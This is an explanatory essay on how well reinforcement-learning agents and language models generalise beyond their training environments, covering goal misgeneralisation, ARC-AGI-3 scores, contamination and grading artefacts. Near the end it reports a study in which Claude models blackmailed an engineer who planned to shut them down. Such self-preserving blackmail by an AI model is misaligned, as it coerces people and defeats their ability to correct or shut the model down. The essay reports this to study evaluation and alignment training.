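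Irpan and Song propose giving the policy all the information it needs to choose the best action. The simplest way is to add the value of gravity to the observation, but they consider this impractical. Another is to include recent history, because the change in speed from one step to the next contains information about gravity. DQN similarly receives the last four frames when it plays Atari games. These remedies change which policies are possible, which makes agents that receive different inputs hard to compare.

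The condition is stricter than some users need. Someone who wants a robot that copes tolerably in any gravity can reasonably train it for the best average score, but should compare its score with the ceiling of 0.7 rather than with 1. A researcher could estimate that ceiling by training another agent with the same inputs on the whole mixture of test environments. Training a separate agent on each variant, as Farebrother and colleagues did with the Atari game modes, would not reveal the ceiling, because each agent would learn the right jump for its own gravity and score 1.

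Memory has also made a large difference to recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between steps and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar effect in that later model, which scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the testing software also preserved its hidden reasoning.

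ARC Prize doesn't consider the first condition unfair. The model receives everything it needs to solve each game and has to decide what to write down, and the same interface works for every company's models. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which seems sensible because they measure different things. It had also checked that people could solve all the games, so impossible games can't explain a low score.

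### Uncertainty about new levels

Even if a test meets Irpan and Song's condition, the best policy for the training levels may not be the best one for new levels. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) demonstrates this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. A correct answer ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong answer gives a reward of −1, and the agent has to guess again with the same picture. One policy, naming the true label, is optimal for every picture.

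With enough practice, an agent can learn the labels of all its training pictures. On a new picture it may be unsure. Suppose its beliefs are 0.60 for "T-shirt", 0.25 for "coat" and 0.15 for "dress". The picture stays the same after a wrong guess, so an agent trained with DQN rates the labels exactly as before and repeats its answer. It will therefore fail forever 40% of the time. An agent that works down the list always succeeds, and the average number of guesses it needs is

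0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.55

If episodes stop after 20 guesses, the agent that repeats itself has an average return of −8, while the one that works down the list averages −0.55. On a familiar picture both are right first time and score 0, so training does not favor the better policy. When Ghosh and colleagues ran the game, DQN and two variants did equally well in training, but DQN did worst on new pictures. One variant worked by elimination, and the other guessed at random after its first mistake.

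Elimination requires memory. Without memory, the best policy is to guess at random, choosing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the agent's belief in it. Here the probabilities are about 47%, 30% and 23%, and the agent needs about 2.8 guesses on average, which is worse than elimination but far better than repeating one answer forever.

Ghosh and colleagues call the general problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the whole state. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know because its training didn't settle it. Each episode has two steps:

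1. Draw an environment M from P(M | data), the probabilities of the possible environments given what the agent saw in training.
2. Let the agent play in M without telling it which environment it is in.

In the guessing game, each M is a different rule for labelling pictures. The rules all agree on the training pictures but may disagree on new ones. The return of a policy in the epistemic POMDP is

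J(π) = E[J_M(π) | data]

If the probabilities assumed before training were right, this is the expected return in the test. The policy that maximises it is therefore the best one for new levels, and it usually needs memory.

That policy can even do worse than another in every training environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. Looking through the windows of each enclosure works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot could instead read a map. It can learn to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it would misread 20% of new maps, looking through the windows works better in a new zoo.

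A poor held-out score can therefore mean that an agent has learned too little, or that it handles uncertainty badly. In the clothing example, the returns of −8 and −0.55 came from agents with identical beliefs. Reporting both the return and how often the first guess is right would separate the two causes.

*Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh's (2021) blog post about the work, gives the example of an agent in a maze that keeps walking into the same wall. Keshari checked another explanation for the similar failure of the Miner agents that always took their most probable action. Several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect, so the probability of the best move might be split between them. But the agents still did worse than random play when the probabilities of equivalent actions were added up before choosing. This makes repeated mistakes the more likely cause, though Keshari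 didn't test for them directly.

The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is, so adding randomness is only a partial solution. The agent should act decisively in a maze like those it knows and explore more in a strange one. Ghosh and colleagues proposed a method called LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels. It penalises each policy for differing too much from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so an action stays available if even one of the four favours it.

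Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels. LEEP did better on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about equally well in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline. They acknowledge that four policies are a crude substitute for the full range of possible environments, but calculating that range exactly is infeasible in most interesting problems.

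### Moving the coin

CoinRun's coin is always at the far right, even in held-out levels, so its standard test can't distinguish an agent that looks for the coin from one that runs right while avoiding obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the usual levels and then moved the coin. They ran similar tests in three other games adapted from Procgen.

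| Game | Training | Test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin at a random accessible place | Ran to the far right, generally ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | A yellow line to reach | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89%) |
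| Keys and chests, with rewards for opening chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents, for example, still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies. By contrast, the agent in the first section that had memorised "four right, four up" had no skill that it could apply to a wrong goal. The coloured objects are a less clear case. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to choose lines.

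The behaviour also fits more than one wrong goal. CoinRun levels end in a wall, so the agents might have learned to go to the wall rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agents went straight through it all 114 times they reached it. But the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had apparently learned to respond to a different cue from the part that chooses actions.

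A simple success rate can hide the problem, because an agent may run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it in 55.5%. The standard agent's skill at staying alive could explain the difference.

That agent had trained on 100,000 levels, so more levels of the same kind don't help. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it wherever it was placed. The cheese maze needed more variety, as agents still relied partly on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner.

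*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner does perfectly in the other 99%, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best return, it may well stop at this policy.

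They propose minimising regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, in whichever level it is greatest:

minimise max [J_M(π*_M) − J_M(π)], with the maximum over all levels M

where π*_M is the best policy for level M. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, and such a level counts fully however rare it is. In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent more often.

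In three simple maze games, agents trained in the ordinary way learned the wrong goal until informative levels made up about 10% of all levels in two games and 1% in the third. Training on high-regret levels generally worked with smaller shares. The best version succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible return, which is rarely available outside such simple games. When the same method had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The approach also needs correct rewards in the unusual levels and a way to find or create those levels.

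The agent in the 2023 CoinRun paper continues to learn on levels with moved coins, without receiving reward, and turns back for coins that the standard agent leaves behind. This could be useful in practice, but those levels are no longer strictly held out, because the agent learns from them.

It may also be possible to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, sometimes adding a second stage with a different object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents chose consistently enough that scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage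 often persisted after the second. Langosco and colleagues' agents had mostly followed colour, so the stronger cue probably depends on the particular objects.

A tester can address this most directly by building levels where following a likely cue no longer achieves the intended goal, as in the version of Pong where the opponent freezes, but someone has to think of the cue first. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in an environment that fits two different goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. More test levels from the same environment can't rule this out, because an agent pursuing either goal would score well on them.

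### How test sets wear out

A test set also becomes less informative as designers use it to choose between versions of an agent. Whiteson and colleagues' open and secret tests were meant to solve this problem.

A hidden test can catch tuning to feedback scores. In the competition to control simulated power networks described in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), teams first received scores in a feedback phase, and the organisers then ran a separate test phase. The winner of the feedback phase in one track lost 10 points out of 100 in the test. The other leading teams scored about the same in both phases and stayed in the same order. Tuning to the feedback had therefore badly distorted one result but not the general ranking.

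Keeping test tasks secret works less well when they closely resemble public ones. The earlier versions of ARC-AGI were puzzles about coloured grids, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report record scores only on unpublished puzzles. But in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation argues that developers can still prepare a model for the hidden puzzles. They can have it write similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The practice puzzles may then cover almost everything in the hidden set, even if no hidden puzzle has leaked.

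The Foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of its benchmark, whether or not anyone intended it, but its published evidence is limited. A Gemini 3 model used the puzzles' standard number for green although its prompt didn't include the colour code. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge raised its score. The recommendation that hidden tasks should differ from any public examples is sound in any case. Fresh levels from a generator such as Procgen's are easy to produce but don't meet this standard.

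Making tasks that differ enough from each other takes a lot of work and money. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small game studio for ARC-AGI-3 and found that inventing games was often harder than programming them. To check that two games were different enough, it tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Automated players then made up to a million random moves to check that nobody could get past the introductory level by luck. About 500 members of the public also tried the games and were paid $115 per 90-minute session, which comes to at least $57,500 before bonuses. Testing a model also costs money, and the Foundation's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 per setting.

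Recent scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games are hard to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that helps a model write a program describing each game's rules and use that program to plan. They reran any game that scored below 80 with a second model or setting and kept the better result, so part of the increase in the average comes from selection. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also reports near-perfect scores on the 25 public games, but cautions that this was not a held-out evaluation. Some of the models were released after the games, so their training data could have included the games.

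Zeng and colleagues also cite results for GPT-5.6 Sol without their software. It scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The model might have done better on the public games because it was familiar with them, or because the unpublished ones are harder. The less the hidden tasks resemble the public ones, the harder it is to tell these explanations apart.

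GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games in September, which is much better evidence that it can master unfamiliar games than a similar score on public ones would be. In one configuration, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. At the launch in March, the best verified score was 0.51%. Scores are now near the maximum because models improved rather than because designers tuned to the test, but the practical consequence is similar. The test can hardly distinguish GPT-6 Astra from anything better, and ARC Prize is already working out what to test next.

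Stricter secrecy limits which agents can take part. ARC Prize's 2026 competition required programs to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that had to use a compressed large language model to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. It learned each game's rules as it played, and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. On the fully private games, which no competitor could have studied, the winning entry scored 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

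## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far knew nothing about their game before training. A language model knows a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, because developers have already trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. After this stage, called pretraining, they often train the model by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome.

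For a maths problem with a known answer, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the usual rule: the reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected return on a task x is then the pass rate p(x), the probability that the model gets x right. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly gives the goal of training as

J(π) = E[p(x)], with x drawn from the training tasks

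Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at each task, and GRPO rates each attempt against the others:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a rating of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that task.

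The same method works for agents that act over many steps. Each action is a piece of text, usually reasoning followed by a command such as "search" or "click". The environment returns more text, and the state is the whole exchange so far.

### Three layers of sameness

For a model that has learned to shop on a simulated website, "the same environment" could mean any of three things in a test:

- The same tasks: the model gets shopping requests that it practised on.
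- New tasks with the same tools: the requests are new, but the website and its commands are unchanged.
- A new environment: the model has to tidy a simulated house, say, with different commands and different replies.

Testing the model on new tasks with the same tools shows whether it has merely memorised answers, but not whether it depends on some feature of the website, since that feature is still there.

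Pretraining also changes what researchers need to measure. The model can do something in every environment before reinforcement learning begins, and some environments are much easier than others. The generalisation gap would mix these differences in difficulty with the effect of training, so the useful number is the change within each test environment e:

gain = J_e(π after training) − J_e(π before training)

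### Five environments compared

Xi and colleagues measured these gains in five text environments. In WebShop, the agent searches for a product matching a description and buys it. In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it finds objects in a grid world. The agents were two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over eight attempts at each test task.

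Xi and colleagues first trained and tested a 7B model within the same environment. They divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones according to how well the model did on them before training. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, while training on hard tasks raised it slightly more, to 81.4. In SearchQA, training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones much less, from 10.4 to 21.1. One possible reason is that a hard WebShop task mostly requires knowing how the shop works, which easy tasks also teach, while a hard question may need facts that the model can't find.

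Training on easy tasks before hard ones, the order they favour, gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment, so it is not a reliable rule.

They then tested each trained model in all five environments. These are the results for the 7B model, with scores from the training environment in bold:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
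|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Gains in the training environment ranged from 14.9 points for SearchQA to 65.4 for ALFWorld and averaged 41.5. In unseen environments the average gain was 3.4 points. Much of that came from BabyAI, where the score rose by 6 to 13 points whichever other environment the model had trained in. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average falls to about 1.7 points.

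The average also combines large gains and large losses. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In the transcripts, the original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA picked out the key details, a skill that both environments reward.

Training on BabyAI cut the agent's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, which WebShop does not, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list. If so, the list, like the opponent's paddle in Pong, is a reliable guide throughout training, and testing the agent on new BabyAI tasks would not reveal that it depends on the list.

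The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 even though that model had the same list. Training on BabyAI with the list hidden would test the explanation directly.

Some environments were also harder to transfer to. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command, so an agent that words a command wrongly gets no hint about how to correct it. The 7B models trained on WebShop and SearchQA both did worse on ALFWorld than the original model.

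These results come from one family of small models and one training algorithm with default settings. Each test had between 90 and 400 tasks, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the difference between averages of 41.5 and 3.4 is far too large to be explained that way.

### Training in several environments

A developer who wants an agent to work in several known environments can train it in all of them. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than one trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score hardly changed.

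Some pairs worked less well. TextCraft scores fell by 9.3 points after further training on SearchQA, the largest drop in an environment the model was trained on first. A model trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 on BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model trained on BabyAI alone.

Training in a second environment didn't reliably help in the remaining three environments, either. When a model trained on TextCraft was also trained on BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. Training order also mattered, as the model trained on BabyAI before SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while the one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0.

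Training in all five environments one after another gave results comparable to training on a random mixture of their tasks. This is encouraging for agents that will be used in those environments, but it doesn't show whether an agent would cope with a new one, because none of the five was held out from training.

### What makes a good training environment

Liu and colleagues looked for the properties of a training environment that help agents perform well in other environments. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or the simulated laboratory SciWorld.

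The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so a drop in its performance there could not have been measured. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting versions. They trained one briefly by reinforcement learning on WebShop and the other by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example transcripts from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld.

When researchers trained a fine-tuned language model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three, all 12 scores fell. For instance, training on WebShop reduced the model's success rate from 21.9% to 17.0% in ALFWorld and from 14.1% to 9.0% in Sokoban.

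In Xi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the 7B model's scores in unseen environments rose in 15 of 20 cases. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Another likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' model had already been trained in three of the four environments and so had more to forget. How well reinforcement learning transfers seems to depend heavily on what the model has already learned.

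Liu and colleagues ranked the four training environments by how well the fine-tuned model did in each of three unseen environments, then added up the ranks, so the best possible total is 3. They compared the totals with how much text the agent has to read in each state and how many steps it takes. Failed attempts count as 50 steps, so the step count also reflects difficulty.

| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Total of ranks elsewhere |
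|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two best training environments have both long states and long attempts. Realism didn't seem to matter. Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, but agents trained on it did better in SciWorld than agents trained on ALFWorld, whose household tasks look much more like laboratory work (13.0% against 10.0%). With only four environments, many other properties would also match this ranking. Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

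In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, to what the agent read in half of the training attempts. The task, the valid actions and the rewards stayed the same. Across both starting versions, 11 of 15 scores in unseen environments improved, and three got worse. The largest improvements were close to ten percentage points. For example, the WebShop score of one agent trained on Sokoban rose from 15.0% to 24.8%.

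This supports the idea that training on cluttered states helps, but the added text made the states more varied as well as longer. The text may have worked for the same reason as the random coloured rectangles in CoinRun, which discouraged agents from relying on incidental details.

The clearest warning about same-environment testing came from agents that had to act without writing out any reasoning. After training on ALFWorld, one such agent succeeded in 77.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.0% for an agent that reasoned. A developer who tested only in ALFWorld would have switched the reasoning off. But in WebShop, the agent without reasoning succeeded in 0.8% of tasks, compared with 15.2% for the agent that reasoned. Agents trained on WebShop, though, did better in Sokoban without reasoning.

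Supervised fine-tuning protected performance in the environments it covered, but not in Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Training on Sokoban reduced the WebShop score from 38.3% to 34.0% with fine-tuning, and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. After training on ALFWorld, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.8% with fine-tuning, but rose slightly without it, from 12.5% to 14.0%.

For developers who don't know where their agent will be used, Liu and colleagues recommend training in environments that give the agent a lot to read and require long plans. They also advise keeping step-by-step reasoning, adding some irrelevant detail and making any earlier fine-tuning as broad as possible. The advice about reasoning and irrelevant detail is better supported than the advice about choosing environments because it rests on direct experiments.

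### Test questions in the pretraining data

Even if researchers keep a task out of reinforcement learning, it may already have been in the model's pretraining data. Web text includes many benchmark questions, often with worked solutions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make a benchmark look held out when it isn't.

Wu and colleagues found strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the questions in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems that researchers often use to test reasoning, during training. They gave the model the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the questions exactly and answered 2% correctly.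 Good mathematical ability alone is unlikely to explain this pattern.

Contamination may explain a strange result that Wu and colleagues reproduced. Reinforcement learning noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 even when rewards were assigned at random, regardless of whether the answer was right, which should teach a model nothing. The same training did little for a Llama model, or made it worse.

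They then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which could not have been in any model's earlier training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

The comparison is imperfect because long arithmetic is a different skill from solving competition problems, and these experiments gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Still, it shows that random rewards are not a general substitute for correct ones.

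Wu and colleagues explain the coin-flip result through GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a typical setting, the probability can rise to at most 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 hits this limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 can never hit it, because the limit would be 1.02. In their analysis, the limit holds back tokens that rise too far and pushes up tokens that fall too far. A token at 0.85 can only be pushed up, so random rewards gradually strengthen whatever the model already favours. If that is a memorised answer, the score goes up. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorisation shortcuts.

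Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the limit provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards, although it makes the model's output more predictable. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another model family, and conclude that contamination can't fully explain the gains.

Researchers therefore still disagree about why random rewards sometimes help, but this doesn't affect the finding that Qwen2.5 can reproduce many MATH-500 questions from memory. A gain on MATH-500 from such a model is weak evidence of better reasoning, whatever reward was used in training. The agent environments are public too, and all five that Xi and colleagues used are older than Qwen2.5, so "unseen" there means only unseen during reinforcement learning.

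### Correct answers in the wrong place

A benchmark can also exaggerate transfer even when its questions are completely new. A program usually has to find the model's final answer in its response before marking it, and reinforcement learning may change where the model writes that answer. The score could then rise because the program finds more of the correct answers, not because the model gives more of them.

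*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a science quiz. The original model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on maths, the model gave the same answer but put the letter in a box, the usual style for final answers in maths. A marking program that reads only boxed answers would mark the first response wrong and the second right.

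On 500 questions from this quiz, training raised accuracy by 30.6 points when such a program marked the responses. When Lyu marked the same responses with a program that also reads answers in the text, the gain was 9.8 points. Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, switching to the second program reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the original gain was a change in format. The share was 77% when language models read the responses independently.

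Not every published result should be reduced by 82%. Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some of the marking programs to benchmarks that their makers don't use them for. In a pair of 32B models trained by a different method, almost none of the gain came from format. The check takes little effort, however, because it only requires marking stored responses a second time.

### Training on an alignment test

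The same question arises when developers train a model to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with misbehavior by its Claude models in fictional tests. In these tests, a model could protect itself or advance its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

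To reduce the model's misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained it only on responses in which it behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the model's ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Training on a very different set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement. This set had about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of test-like dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

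The model trained on dilemmas and the model trained on advice did equally well on the original test. In a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models that had not trained on such dilemmas.

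This is worse than ordinary overfitting because the test had been a useful warning of a wider problem, and the training removed the warning but left most of the problem.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also tested variety in reinforcement learning by taking ordinary conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and adding descriptions of irrelevant tools and more varied background instructions. With these additions, the model improved faster on the blackmail tests, even though it never had to use a tool in training. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, details irrelevant to the task made the training more useful outside the training environment.

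The audit is held out from this training, but it is Anthropic's own and covers a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations the audit doesn't include.

### Larger models and unseen games

In their experiments on agents, Xi and Liu and their colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, each trained in a handful of environments. Leading laboratories train much larger models on far more varied tasks, and Kutasov and colleagues write that the range of environments is growing rapidly. If variety and scale improve transfer, results from the small models will underestimate how well the larger ones transfer.

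Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games from the previous section, suggest that they do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) points out that models can't have memorised the hidden games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives early scores on unpublished games of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

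By November 2026 the best models had almost perfect scores. The table, from ARC Prize's *Results*, compares three of them with three cheaper or smaller models. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are the older grid puzzles, which involve no interaction.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
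| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

The strongest models can master unfamiliar games, so the weak transfer in small models is not a general limit of language models. The other three rows show that a familiar type of test can be misleading. Inkling 2 Small is only two points behind GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1 but fails almost completely at the games. Developers have had years to prepare models for grid puzzles, which may have raised those scores without improving the models' ability to explore. The games may also be harder.

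The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in many environments. Pretraining, model size and the handling of memory also changed, and comparing finished models can't separate their effects. To do that, researchers would need to run an experiment like Xi and colleagues' on a much larger model, adding training environments one at a time and testing the model in others.

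These games are also only partly unfamiliar. In its analysis of GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. An agent in an office must handle vague requests, colleagues who change their minds and software that sometimes fails. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that an agent can learn new rules by experiment, but much weaker evidence that it can do office work.

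### When a narrow test is enough

Many agents don't need to transfer to other environments. Suppose a firm trains a small model to process orders in its own stock system and will use it for nothing else. The target distribution is next month's orders in that system, so the right test uses new orders with the same tools. A low score in ALFWorld would be no reason to reject the agent. Xi and colleagues found that training produced large gains on new tasks in the same environment, even when those tasks were harder than the training tasks, which is encouraging for such a firm.

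A few tasks from elsewhere needn't change this conclusion. The 7B model trained on BabyAI did unusually badly in WebShop, but it gained 21.8 points in BabyAI and lost 18.3 in WebShop. If a share w of its work were in WebShop and the rest in BabyAI, the average change in its score would be

21.8 × (1 − w) − 18.3 × w

This is positive as long as w is below about 54%. The firm could do even better by keeping the original model and sending the WebShop tasks to it.

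However, the stock system has to stay as it was in the test. If a software update removed a menu the agent relied on, the agent's performance might collapse, as the BabyAI agent's did in WebShop. The firm should therefore test again after every update. It could also hide or reorder parts of the interface beforehand to find out what the agent depends on.

Kutasov and colleagues apply similar reasoning to safety. They think it is sensible to train directly on the cases that matter when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). They saw blackmail differently, as a sign of a much broader failure. If the firm's agent can also read staff email, a perfect record on orders is no evidence of what it would do with a damaging secret, so the firm needs to test that separately.
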